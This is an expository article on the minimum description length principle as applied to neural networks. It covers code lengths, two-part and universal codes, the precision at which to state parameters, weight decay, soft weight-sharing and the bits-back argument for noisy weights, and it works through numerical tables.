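# Minimum description length and the precision of neural network weights

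## What does it mean to measure a model's simplicity in bits?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between models of data. Roos's *Minimum Description Length Principle* states that the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, including the description of the model itself. The reasoning is that any regularity in data can be used to describe the data more briefly, so finding a shorter description means learning something about the data.

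Simplicity in bits can be defined exactly by imagining a sender and a receiver. The sender has a set of training examples, each pairing an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, with its correct label. The receiver has the same inputs but no labels. The sender wants to communicate the labels in as few bits as possible, and may do so by fitting a model to the examples, then sending the model and a correction for each case where its output differs from the label. The receiver runs the model on each input and applies any correction to recover the exact label. Sending the model saves bits only if it shortens the corrections by more than the model's own length. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) set up the problem this way for neural networks.

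A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the correct ones. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data exactly. A perfect fit is then weak evidence that the network has learned any regularity in the data, which is one reason to measure its simplicity separately.

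### Probabilities as code lengths

Suppose the sender has to transmit a long string of the symbols a, b, c and d. The simplest code uses two bits for each symbol: 00, 01, 10 and 11. But if a appears half the time, b a quarter of the time, and c and d an eighth of the time each, then using 0 for a, 10 for b, 110 for c and 111 for d reduces the average to 1.75 bits per symbol. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends without separators. Codes with this property are called prefix codes.

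In this code, a symbol of probability p has a codeword of exactly −log₂ p bits. In any prefix code, a fraction 2^(−L) of all possible messages begin with a given codeword of length L. No message can begin with two different codewords, so these fractions add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. This limits the number of short codewords (the one-bit codeword for a uses half the total) and means the fractions behave like probabilities. Every prefix code corresponds to a probability distribution, and every distribution has a prefix code with lengths −log₂ p, rounded up. Shannon's coding theorem adds that if the symbols follow the distribution, no other code has a shorter average length. The rounding hardly matters because, as Grünwald (2004) points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the sender can design one code for the whole sequence, so that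 rounding adds at most one bit to the entire message.

Sender and receiver must agree on the code before they see the data, because afterwards anyone could design a code that gives the observed data set the codeword "1". If they fix the code beforehand, the chance that it shortens a string of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million, so a large saving means that the data have the structure the code was built to exploit.

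The usual loss functions are message lengths. A network that classifies digits gives a probability to each of the ten labels, and the sender can use those probabilities to build a code. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, encoding that label takes 0.15 bits. At a probability of 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits, twice the 3.3 bits that the sender would need without a model. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is this length calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

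Squared error takes one more step. An arbitrary real number needs infinitely many bits, so sender and receiver first agree to round errors to some fine tolerance t. Hinton and van Camp then code the errors as if they came from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When the correct value is d and the network's output is y, the cost in nats is

−log t + log √(2π) + log σ + (d − y)² / 2σ².

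With t and σ fixed, only the last term depends on the network, and it is proportional to the squared error. An error of size σ adds half a nat to the message, and an error of 3σ adds four and a half. If the errors aren't Gaussian, the receiver still decodes them correctly, but the message is longer than it had to be.

### The two-part code

The loss covers only the corrections. The full message is a two-part code, with length

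L(model) + L(data given model),

and the simplest version of MDL picks the model that makes this sum smallest. Grünwald explains the effect with polynomials. For any n points with different horizontal positions there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through all of them, so somebody who looks only for the smallest error will end up with a curve that follows every accident of the sample.

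An invented example shows how the sum deals with this. Take twenty points whose heights have a standard deviation of 10, rounded to the nearest 0.1. Let each coefficient of a polynomial cost 10 bits, and let the errors travel in a Gaussian code whose σ equals the typical (root-mean-square) error of the fit. Leaving out the few bits that state σ and the degree, the lengths are these:

| Model | Typical error | L(model), bits | L(data given model), bits | Total, bits |
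|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curve | 10 | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| Straight line | 4 | 20 | 147 | 167 |
| Cubic | 0.5 | 40 | 87 | 127 |
| Fifth degree | 0.47 | 60 | 86 | 146 |
| Nineteenth degree | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The cubic gives the shortest total description. The straight line takes few bits to describe, but it underfits and leaves large errors to send. The nineteenth-degree curve leaves no errors, but describing it takes more bits than sending the heights with no curve at all. Ten bits per coefficient is also an underestimate for this curve, because hitting twenty points exactly requires coefficients with many more digits.

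With more data, MDL could select the fifth-degree curve instead of the cubic. The fifth-degree curve takes 20 more bits to describe but saves about 0.09 bits per data point. If that saving reflects a real pattern and not fitted noise, it will persist in a larger sample, and the total saving will exceed the 20 extra bits after about 225 points. MDL can therefore select increasingly complicated models as data accumulate. For this reason, Grünwald rejects the complaint that MDL assumes a simple world. He treats the preference for simple models as a small-sample strategy that can be sensible even when the process behind the data is very complicated.

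The same calculation works for a neural network, with weights in place of coefficients, but the result depends on how many bits each weight is given. A common computer format uses 32 bits per weight, so a network with a million weights would take 32 million bits to send. The labels of 60,000 digit pictures take only about 200,000 bits to send without a model, so sending the network at that precision would make the message far longer. This count assumes that the receiver needs all 32 bits of every weight, just as the table assumed ten bits per coefficient, and the right precision is a separate question.

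### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

L(model) depends on the code for models, and by Kraft's inequality such a code corresponds to a probability distribution over models. This distribution is the prior, which sender and receiver agree on before they see the data. A model with prior probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode.

Bayes' rule uses the data to turn the prior into the posterior. It multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and each possibility has a prior of one quarter. After one toss that lands heads, the posterior probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This calculation is easy with four candidates, but in most realistic problems the exact posterior is too hard to handle, as Honkela and Valpola (2004) note in *Variational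 Learning and Bits-Back Coding*. People therefore use an approximate posterior from some convenient family.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, in bits. It is the expected number of extra bits that a sender pays for coding samples from a distribution Q with a code built for a different distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)].

Let Q be the posterior over the four coins and P the prior. Encoding a sample from the posterior takes 1.85 bits on average with the best code for the posterior, but the prior's code uses 2 bits for every coin. The divergence is the difference, 0.15 bits, which is small because one toss gives little information about the coin. After ten heads in a row, the posterior puts about 95 per cent on the 0.8 coin and the divergence rises to 1.69 bits. It can never exceed 2 bits, the length of the prior's code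 for one coin.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. A posterior that rules out three of the coins has a divergence of 2 bits from the prior. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because a code built for that posterior has no codewords for the three excluded coins.

### Universal codes

A two-part code, which names a coin and then sends the tosses, is rather wasteful. A single heads takes 2 bits for the coin and 0.32 for the toss, while a sender with no model would use one bit. No code lets the sender use whichever coin fits best without extra bits to say which. For one toss, the best-fitting coin gives a probability of 0.8 to heads (the 0.8 coin) and 0.8 to tails (the 0.2 coin). These add up to 1.6, but Kraft's inequality allows a total of at most 1.

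For any data, a universal code achieves a length close to that of the best candidate code in hindsight. Grünwald defines "close" to mean that the excess grows more slowly than the number of observations. The two-part code easily meets this requirement in the coin example, since its excess stays at 2 bits however many tosses follow.

Other universal codes don't specify a model. A Bayesian mixture code averages the probabilities that the candidates give the data, weighted by the prior. The four coins give heads an average probability of one half, so a single heads takes 1 bit instead of 2.32. With the same prior, a mixture code is never longer than the two-part code, because the average includes the best candidate's contribution plus those of the others. The normalised maximum likelihood code takes the highest probability that any candidate gives each outcome, here 0.8 for heads and 0.8 for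 tails, and divides both by their sum, 1.6, so that they add up to 1. Its code length exceeds the best candidate's by the same amount for every data set, and no other code has a smaller excess in the worst case. A prequential code predicts each piece of data from the pieces before it.

Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, found that normalised maximum likelihood, mixture and predictive codes all reach the same length, which they call the stochastic complexity, up to terms that vanish as the data grow. For well-behaved models with k parameters and n observations, this length exceeds that of the best fit by about (k/2) log n plus a constant. With ten thousand observations, each parameter therefore adds roughly 6.6 bits. The formula assumes that k stays fixed while n grows, which is far from true of an overparameterised network,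 with more weights than data.

Modern MDL allows any universal code. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) describe the two-part code as the oldest and simplest of these. They report that some enthusiasts once expected it to give inherently better estimates. In thirty years of work, researchers found no conceptual or mathematical reason to expect this.

### Origins, and a disagreement about priors

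Ray Solomonoff first proposed compact coding as a basis for inference in the early 1960s. His ideal description of a data set was the shortest computer program that prints it. The length of that program is now called the data set's Kolmogorov complexity. No general procedure can compute it, so practical versions of his approach use weaker description languages.

Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed one of the first such measures, an objective way to judge how well a collection of things has been sorted into classes. Their message lists and describes the classes, then gives each thing's class and its deviation from the class average. The best classification is the one that makes the message shortest. Adding a class lengthens the descriptions but shortens the list of deviations. They also worked out how precisely to state each class's average,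 and wrote a program, SNOB, whose first results agreed well with conventional taxonomy. The method later became known as minimum message length. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, counted the digits needed to write down a time series and showed that minimising this count determines both the number of parameters in a model and their values. He knew of Wallace's work by then, but according to Grünwald he developed his ideas mostly independently.

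The two schools disagree about what a prior is. For Wallace and his colleagues, it expresses belief. The sender writes down how plausible each model seems and designs a two-part code that is shortest on average if those beliefs are right. Rissanen refused to assume that any distribution had generated the data. He saw a prior as a device for getting short codes, which should be chosen to keep the worst-case excess code length small. His view has an advantage when the models are known to be false. For example, a spam filter that treats the words of an email as independent is wrong about language but still filters spam quite well. A strict believer in subjective priors has trouble explaining what a degree of belief in such a model could mean.

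Rissanen's approach still requires some judgement. For many common models, including a Gaussian with unknown mean, the sum that normalises the maximum likelihood code is infinite, and the user has to weight some parameter values above others to make it finite. Grünwald and Roos call this weighting a luckiness function. The user gives high values to the parameters for which they hope to do well with little data, without claiming that those parameters are likely to be true. Grünwald and Roos concede that the choice often has a subjective element. Grünwald reports that the two schools often arrive at similar results in practice.

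## Why would a weight that can be stated roughly make a network simpler?

A network's weights, like its errors, are real numbers, so the sender has to round each weight to one of a limited set of evenly spaced values. Wider spacing leaves fewer values, so specifying one takes fewer bits. Halving the spacing doubles the number of values and adds one bit. If a network's outputs hardly change when a weight changes, the sender can use wide spacing for that weight without making the corrections much longer. This shortens the whole message, so the network is simpler by the MDL definition.

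Sender and receiver also round the data, but this doesn't affect which model gives the shortest message because it adds the same number of bits under every model (Lanterman, 2000, *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*). Rounding the parameters is harder to deal with because it changes both parts of the message.

### The best step for one number

Suppose the sender has n measurements from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. Sender and receiver agree that the mean lies in a range of width R and treat all values in it as equally likely. If the sender states the mean in steps of d, the range contains R/d possible values, so stating one takes ln(R/d) nats.

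Rounding also lengthens the second part of the message. The Gaussian code for the measurements is shortest when it is centred on their own average. If the stated mean is off by f, the sum of squared deviations grows by n·f² and the code by n·f²/2 nats. The rounding error f lies somewhere between −d/2 and d/2. If all values in between are equally likely, its mean square is d²/12. The expected cost of choosing the step d is therefore

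ln(R/d) + n·d²/24 nats.

As the step d widens, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative of their sum, −1/d + n·d/12, to zero gives the best step, d = √(12/n). Wallace and Boulton derived this in 1968 for the class averages in their classification method. For measurements with standard deviation σ, their step is σ√(12/n).

With R = 12.8 and n = 1,200, the costs are as follows:

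| Step | Stating the mean, bits | Extra bits for the data | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.025 | 9 | 0.05 | 9.05 |

The best step is 0.1, which gives 128 possible values, so the mean takes 7 bits to state. Doubling or halving the step adds at most about a bit, but making it four times too wide adds many more.

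The average of 1,200 measurements has a standard error of about 0.03. Rounding it in steps of 0.1 adds a typical error of the same size. Further digits would mostly reflect random variation in this sample. With a hundred times more data, the standard error and the best step are both ten times smaller. Stating the mean then takes 10.3 bits, 3.3 more than before.

### Curvature sets the precision

For parameters other than a mean, the Fisher information from the whole data set, I, takes the place of n, and the best step is √(12/I). The Fisher information measures how sharply the code length of the data curves upwards as the parameter moves away from its best value. When it curves sharply, small rounding errors add many bits, so the step has to be finer than when the curve is nearly flat.

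Parameters of the same model can therefore need different precisions. In the example above, the curvature for the standard deviation is twice that for the mean, so its best step is about 0.07 instead of 0.1. The precision can also depend on the parameter's value. If the data are 1,200 counts of random events (a Poisson distribution), the best step is 0.1 when the average is 1, but 1 when the average is 100.

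This can even change which value gives the shortest message. The usual estimate of a Poisson average is the total count divided by the number of observations. Lanterman shows that the minimum message length estimate adds half an event to the total first, because a slightly higher average can be stated more roughly. Ten observations with 20 events between them give 2.05 instead of 2. The general rule behind this estimate, the Wallace–Freeman criterion, picks the parameters θ that minimise

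−log p(data given θ) − log π(θ) + ½ log I(θ),

where π is the prior density. With several parameters, I is a matrix and its determinant goes into the last term. Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory and First-Order Bias of the Wallace-Freeman Estimator*, show that the prior and curvature terms together move the estimate by an amount proportional to 1/n. With plenty of data and few parameters, the usual estimate and this one are nearly the same.

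The derivation averages over rounding errors, so it must assume how they are distributed. Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, avoided this by minimising the description length at the largest possible error. For the Gaussian mean, that gives a step of 2/√n, or 0.058 in the example, and adds 0.8 bits to the parameter's code. He also removed the need to agree on a range by dividing the rounded parameter by its step, which gives a whole number, and using a code for whole numbers of any size. Because that code covers every whole number, it needs about 13 bits for the number 100, whereas 7 are enough if the receiver knows that there are only 128 possibilities.

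### The (k/2)·log n formula

Since the best step shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, each parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. For k parameters the total is

(k/2)·log₂ n bits,

plus terms that don't grow with n. Four times as much data justifies one more bit per parameter. The same leading term appeared earlier for codes that never send a parameter. Hansen and Yu, in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, explain why it keeps coming back. Rissanen had proved that not knowing which member of a regular k-parameter family produced the data costs at least about (k/2)·log n extra bits, whatever the code.

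Hansen and Yu also give an example with real data, a record of whether the volatility of the Dow Jones share index rose or fell on each of 6,429 days. One code states the exact number of rises, which takes 13 bits, and then sends the sequence using the matching probability, for a total of 5,789 bits. An exact count is more precise than the data justify, since the formula ½ log₂ n gives only 6.3 bits for 6,429 days. A mixture code takes 5,782 bits, which is 6 bits more than the sequence alone takes at its best-fitting probability and very close to the formula's result.

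Statisticians know the same expression as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Gideon Schwarz derived it in 1978 without reference to codes. He approximated the probability that a Bayesian mixture assigns to the data by treating the peak around the best parameters as Gaussian, and kept only the terms that grow with n. The BIC selects the model that minimizes −log p(data given the best parameters) + (k/2)·log n. Hansen and Yu confirm that this is a valid code length, up to a constant.

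The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Different parameter values must give different distributions. Otherwise the sender pays to distinguish between descriptions of the same thing.
- The code length must curve upwards in every direction around the best parameters. Makalic and Schmidt require even the smallest curvature to grow without limit as data accumulate. If the data have no bearing on a parameter, its curvature is zero and the best step is infinitely wide. The parameter then needs no bits at all, but the formula still counts ½ log₂ n for it.
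- The best parameters must stay away from the edge of the allowed region. For a coin, as Grünwald and Roos explain, the fraction of heads has to keep some fixed distance from 0 and 1.
- There must be many data points per parameter, because the formula leaves out a constant for each one. With few data, those constants can outweigh the logarithm.

Lanterman repeats a referee's warning that people often use such formulas without checking the conditions. For the network with a million weights and 60,000 digit pictures, the formula gives about 8 million bits, about forty times the length of the labels. That figure can't be trusted, because neural networks break the first two assumptions, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) note in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, and this network also breaks the last. The trade-off between a wide step and a good fit still applies to each weight, because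 it doesn't depend on the formula.

### Weight decay as a crude description length

The simplest way to send a network's weights is to round them all with the same fine step and code them with a Gaussian prior, just as Hinton and van Camp coded the errors. If the prior has mean zero and a fixed standard deviation s, the only part of the cost that depends on a weight w is

w²/2s² nats.

Training the network to minimise the whole message then means minimising

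(sum of squared errors)/2σ² + (sum of squared weights)/2s².

Neural network researchers were already using this sum, which they called weight decay. The second term pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. A weight that matters for the outputs stays away from zero because shrinking it would increase the errors, while one that doesn't matter decays.

Weight decay often improves predictions on new data. Hinton and van Camp saw this as a vindication of the crude description length behind it, but the support is rather weak. Only the ratio of σ² to s² affects the result, and they recommend choosing it by testing several values on held-out data, which selects for good predictions rather than a short message.

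Hinton and van Camp's main complaint was that the number of bits this code uses for a weight depends on the weight's probability density under the prior but not on the precision it needs. They called the fixed step "a terrible waste of bits". For example, with a prior of standard deviation 1 and a step of 0.01, two weights that both equal 0.5 take 8.1 bits each, even if one has to be accurate to within 0.005 and the other could be anywhere between 0 and 1 without affecting the outputs. For the second weight, it would be enough to give the interval from 0 to 1, which has a probability of 0.34 under the prior and so takes only 1.6 bits.

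Weight decay puts the same penalty on both weights, so training with it does not favor solutions in which many weights can be stated roughly. It keeps the prior density from the Wallace–Freeman criterion but drops the curvature term. Honkela and Valpola note more generally that, if the precisions are ignored, minimizing the length of a two-part code amounts to choosing the parameters with the highest posterior density.

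### Other ways to limit the information in the weights

Before 1993, people had several other ways to keep the description of the weights short. One was to use fewer connections, in the hope that each remaining weight didn't hold too much information. Another was to force groups of weights to be equal, so that the sender stated each shared value once. Hinton and van Camp say this can be very effective when the groups follow a natural symmetry of the task, but somebody has to know the symmetry beforehand.

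A third way is to allow only a few values for each weight and give each value a probability p, so that describing a weight takes −log₂ p bits. The bits are then easy to count, but the network is hard to train, because training follows the slope of the loss and a description length that jumps from one allowed value to the next has no useful slope.

*Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1992) keeps the penalty on the weights smooth but replaces the single Gaussian prior centred on zero with a mixture of several Gaussians, whose centres and widths adapt as the network learns. Each Gaussian pulls the weights it accounts for towards its centre, so training determines which weights become nearly equal. As a group of weights tightens, its Gaussian can become narrower, which gives those weights a higher density and a lower penalty.

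They tested this on a small problem, which they describe in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*. The network received ten random binary digits and the same ten digits shifted one place to the left or right, and had to tell the direction of the shift. There were only 100 training examples, and every method fitted them almost perfectly. On new examples, the results were very different:

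| Training method | Correct on new examples |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 67% |
| Stopping early, using held-back data | 84% |
| Weight elimination, a penalty mainly on small weights | 90% |
| Mixture of five Gaussians | 96% |
| Mixture of ten Gaussians | 97% |

The final weights had no significant cluster at zero. Penalties that push weights towards zero are based on the assumption that a network has many unnecessary weights, which was wrong here. On a second task, predicting yearly sunspot numbers, the learned mixture was close to two Gaussians centred on zero, one narrow and one broad. The prediction error, relative to the variance of the data, fell from 0.086 with weight elimination to 0.072, a smaller gain than on the first task.

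The Gaussian mixture describes the distribution of weights better than a single Gaussian and shortens the code for weights with similar values, but it uses the same fine precision for every weight. A weight with an unusual value still needs a long code, even if the network would work just as well with a very rough version of it.

### Why not give every weight its own step?

The calculation for one parameter suggests measuring the curvature for each weight and rounding the weight with the step √(12/I). The first difficulty is that the receiver needs to know the steps. Each step is a real number too, so the sender must round it with a second step, which the receiver also needs to know, and so on. According to Lanterman, Wallace and Freeman argued that the effect of this regress is small, and replaced the curvature for the observed data with its average over all the data sets that the model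 could produce. This average depends only on the parameters, so the sender and receiver can work out a grid in advance.

Agreeing on a grid in advance is practical for a mean and a standard deviation. In a network, the right step for one weight depends on the values of many others, which the receiver doesn't know until it has decoded the message. A grid agreed in advance would have to divide up a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. According to Makalic and Schmidt, finding the best code of this kind is intractable even for ordinary statistical models, except in special cases with few dimensions.

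Weights also interact. Raising one weight and lowering another may leave the outputs unchanged, although changing either one alone would spoil them. The pair then has a flat direction, which the sender can exploit only by rounding combinations of weights instead of each weight separately. Lanterman shows how to find these combinations from the matrix of curvatures, but for a million weights this matrix has a million rows and a million columns.

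Rounding also complicates training. The rounding steps are supposed to influence which weights the network learns, so they would need recalculating every time the weights change, and the rounded values would still move in jumps. David MacKay had studied how small changes in the weights of a trained network affect its outputs. Hinton and van Camp wanted precision to count during training, so that the network could trade it against the size of its errors. They replaced rounding with Gaussian noise, whose spread can change smoothly along with the weight's mean. At first this seems worse, because the sender would need two numbers for every weight, a mean and a spread, and would have to choose a precision for both.

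## How does the bits-back argument put a price on a noisy weight?

In Hinton and van Camp's scheme, the sender picks one precise value for each weight at random from that weight's noise distribution, and sends the value without the distribution's mean or spread. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, they can repeat the training to find the mean and spread, and then work out which random bits the sender used to pick the value. If those bits belonged to something else the sender wanted to send, they took up no extra space, so under the bits-back argument the sender can deduct them from the length of the message.

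### Getting the random bits back

Hinton and Zemel (1996), in *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, explain the deduction with a simple example. A sender can describe the same data in two equally good ways, each E bits long, and also has to send an unrelated string of incompressible random bits. The sender uses the next bit of that string to choose between the descriptions. After decoding the data, the receiver can work out that there were two equally good descriptions, and infers the bit from the one that was sent. The E-bit message delivers both the data and one extra bit, so the data itself took only E − 1 bits.

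When the options have different probabilities, a decoder can pick one using random bits. The earlier code uses 0 for *a*, 10 for *b*, 110 for *c* and 111 for *d*. Decoding fair coin tosses with it produces *a* with probability 1/2, *b* with probability 1/4, and *c* and *d* with probability 1/8 each. A string that starts with 110 produces *c* and uses up three tosses. Anyone who sees the *c* can encode it again and get 110 back. Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables Using Bits Back Coding*, point out that standard compression algorithms can do this for any distribution the user chooses.

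For a network, the steps are as follows:

1. The sender trains the network with noisy weights, which gives each weight a posterior Q.
2. The sender takes random bits from the second message and uses them to draw a precise value w for each weight from Q, to within a very fine tolerance t.
3. The sender encodes w with the code for the prior P. This takes −log t − log P(w), because the probability of landing in an interval of width t is about t times the density.
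4. The sender encodes the corrections that a network with these precise weights needs.
5. The receiver decodes the weights, runs the network on the inputs and applies the corrections, which gives all the correct labels.
6. The receiver runs the sender's learning program on the inputs and labels, and obtains the same Q.
7. From Q and w, the receiver recovers the random bits from step 2. There are −log t − log Q(w) of them.

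Step 6 works only if the program gives the same result every time. The receiver also needs the random initial weights, but Hinton and van Camp note that these add nothing to the net length. The sender also uses spare bits to draw these weights and codes them with the distribution they were drawn from, so the receiver recovers all of those bits.

Subtracting the refund in step 7 from the cost in step 3 leaves log Q(w) − log P(w). Its average over all the values that the sender might draw is

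KL(Q‖P) = ∫ Q(w) log [Q(w) / P(w)] dw.

The tolerance t cancels out because a finer tolerance adds as many bits to the message as it adds random bits to the choice of weight, and the receiver recovers all the random bits. The sender doesn't have to choose a step size for each weight, or a second step size for stating the first, because it never sends the mean or variance of Q.

Honkela and Valpola credit the scheme to Wallace's *Classification by minimum-message-length inference* (1991), a paper for a 1990 conference. Hinton and van Camp named it. It is still used to measure the complexity of neural networks, for instance in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025).

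### The price of a Gaussian weight

If the prior is a Gaussian with mean μp and standard deviation σp, and the posterior is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the price is

KL(Q‖P) = ln(σp/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μp)² − σp²] / 2σp² nats.

The first term depends on precision and grows by one bit each time σ halves. The second depends mostly on how far the weight has moved from the centre of the prior.

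Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior mean is 0.5 and the tolerance is 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth. The average numbers of bits are then:

| Posterior standard deviation | Sent | Refunded | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 21.5 | 18.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 21.69 | 21.05 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 22.23 | 22.05 | 0.18 |

With a tolerance of 2⁻³⁰, the numbers sent and refunded all rise by 10 and the prices stay the same.

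Weight decay gives two weights of 0.5 the same penalty, even if one must be accurate to within 0.005 and the other could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the bits-back argument, if the spread of each weight's posterior matches its tolerance, the first weight takes about 7.9 bits to describe and the second about 1.3.

For a whole network, Hinton and van Camp give each weight its own mean and variance and treat the noise in different weights as independent. The weight cost is then the sum of the separate prices. (If the noise ought to be correlated, this sum is too high.)

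### How much noise should a weight have?

Noise makes a weight cheaper to send but adds errors that the sender has to correct. The best compromise is easy to find if the loss is quadratic. Suppose that moving a weight away from its best-fitting value w* raises the average loss per example by h(w − w*)²/2, so that h is the curvature per example. Over n examples, noise with variance σ² adds n·h·σ²/2 nats to the corrections on average. The part of the price that depends on σ is −ln σ + σ²/2σp². Differentiating the sum with respect to σ² and setting the result to zero gives

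n·h/2 + 1/2σp² − 1/2σ² = 0, so σ² = 1/(n·h + 1/σp²).

Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* uses the same derivatives for networks of almost any design, replacing n·h with the average second derivative of the loss. Second derivatives are slow to compute in a large network, so Graves approximates them with squared first derivatives. This approximation should improve as the network fits the data better.

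The mean settles at a compromise too. With a prior centred on zero, the best mean is w* multiplied by n·h/(n·h + 1/σp²), so a weight that the data hardly constrain stays close to zero. Here are the results for 1,000 examples, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a best-fitting value of 0.5:

| Curvature per example | Best mean | Best noise (standard deviation) | Price, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 4.4 |
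| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With plenty of data, the best noise has variance 1/(n·h). Rounding with the best step, √(12/I), gives an error with the same variance, because the Fisher information I of the whole data set corresponds to n·h. Noise takes slightly fewer bits than rounding does. For the mean of 1,200 measurements in a range of 12.8, it takes 7.5 bits in total, compared with 7.7 for the best rounding step. As data accumulate, the number of bits needed for a weight that matters grows as ½ log₂ n, as in the (k/2)·log n formula.

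The formula counts even the weights that have no effect on the network's outputs. Under bits-back, such a weight can have a posterior equal to its prior, so it adds no bits to the message, however much data there is.

A network with few weights can still take many bits to describe. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a single weight could in principle hold an entire text corpus as a string of bits. For that weight to be useful, its posterior would have to be so narrow that encoding it would take roughly as many bits as the string contains.

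### Bayes' rule gives the shortest message

Adding the expected length of the corrections to the weight cost gives the variational code length of the labels D:

L(Q) = KL(Q‖P) + average over Q of [−log p(D given w)].

Honkela and Valpola ask which Q makes this as short as possible. Written out in full, L(Q) is the average over Q of

log Q(w) − log P(w) − log p(D given w).

By Bayes' rule, P(w) · p(D given w) equals p(w given D) · p(D). The first factor is the exact posterior. The second, the model evidence, is the probability of the labels averaged over the whole prior. Substituting these gives

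L(Q) = KL(Q‖exact posterior) − log p(D).

The evidence, p(D), doesn't depend on Q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The message is therefore shortest when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior, and its length is then −log p(D). Any other Q lengthens the message by its KL divergence from the exact posterior.

The earlier example of the four coins makes this easy to check. After a single heads, the average lengths in bits are:

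| Choice of Q | Naming the coin | Sending the toss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 0.8 coin | 2 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| All four equally likely | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Exact posterior | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 |

The evidence for heads is one half, which gives a minimum code length of 1 bit. Choosing the coin from the exact posterior achieves this minimum, while always choosing the best-fitting coin gives the ordinary two-part code.

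Bayesian statisticians minimise the same quantity in variational inference. They look for the distribution closest to the exact posterior within a convenient family, such as independent Gaussians. They can't calculate that distance, but they can calculate L(Q), which differs from it only by a constant. Training a network to have a short bits-back message is therefore the same calculation as fitting an approximate posterior to its weights.

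The identity also makes a long message hard to interpret. The network may need a lot of information to fit the labels, or the chosen family may contain nothing close to the exact posterior. Honkela and Valpola say that it is usually impossible to work out how much of the length comes from a poor approximation, because that would require the exact posterior.

### Is the refund real if there is no second message?

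Most people who train a network have nothing else to send. A million weights like the one with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 would take 21.5 million bits to send. To get 18.7 million of them back, the sender has to start with 18.7 million random bits that the receiver wants. The labels of 60,000 digit pictures take up only about 200,000 bits.

Townsend and colleagues note that a sender who compresses a single item, with no extra information to send, gets no bits back, and that the way to shorten the message is then to choose the single most probable value of the hidden variables. For a network with a Gaussian prior on its weights, choosing the most probable weights is again weight decay.

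This doesn't trouble Hinton and Zemel, because they have no interest in sending the data. They call the communication game "only a device" for deriving a quantity to minimise during training.

Sometimes the sender can borrow the random bits from later in the same message. *Mixtures*, a web page on minimum message length methods, describes how to do this when sorting things into overlapping classes. If a thing lies midway between two classes, the sender uses the first bit of the rest of the message to choose the class, then leaves that bit out. The receiver can tell from the thing's measurements that the two classes were equally likely, and puts the bit back. This saves one bit, exactly as if the sender had added up the thing's probabilities under the two classes. The method fails for a network's weights because Q depends on all the labels, so the receiver can't compute Q until the message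 about the labels is over, and by then there are no later bits to borrow.

Townsend and colleagues had many pictures to send, so they could chain them, using the compressed bits of one picture as the random bits for the next. Their network described each picture with a few dozen hidden variables. Starting the chain took about 400 bits. The method used 0.19 bits per pixel on black-and-white pictures of digits, which matches the theoretical length to two decimal places, and 1.41 on greyscale ones, where the theoretical length was 1.39. These experiments show that the bits-back calculation holds in practice, but they relied on chaining many pictures, and a network's weights are sent only once.

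In *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024) recovered bits from the weights of a single network. They worked with language models that another method had already pruned, which left each layer block with weights that can be rotated without changing the model's outputs. Storing the weights in one particular orientation wastes the bits that specify the orientation. Their program reads bits that it has already written, turns them into a random rotation, applies it and stores the rotated weights. The decoder can work out the rotation from the weights, so it needs no training data, and the parts of the model outside the blocks supply the starting bits. This made the models 3 to 5 per cent smaller. The saving is modest because it comes only from spreading Q over weights that give identical outputs, whereas the bits-back argument also counts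 weights that are about as good.

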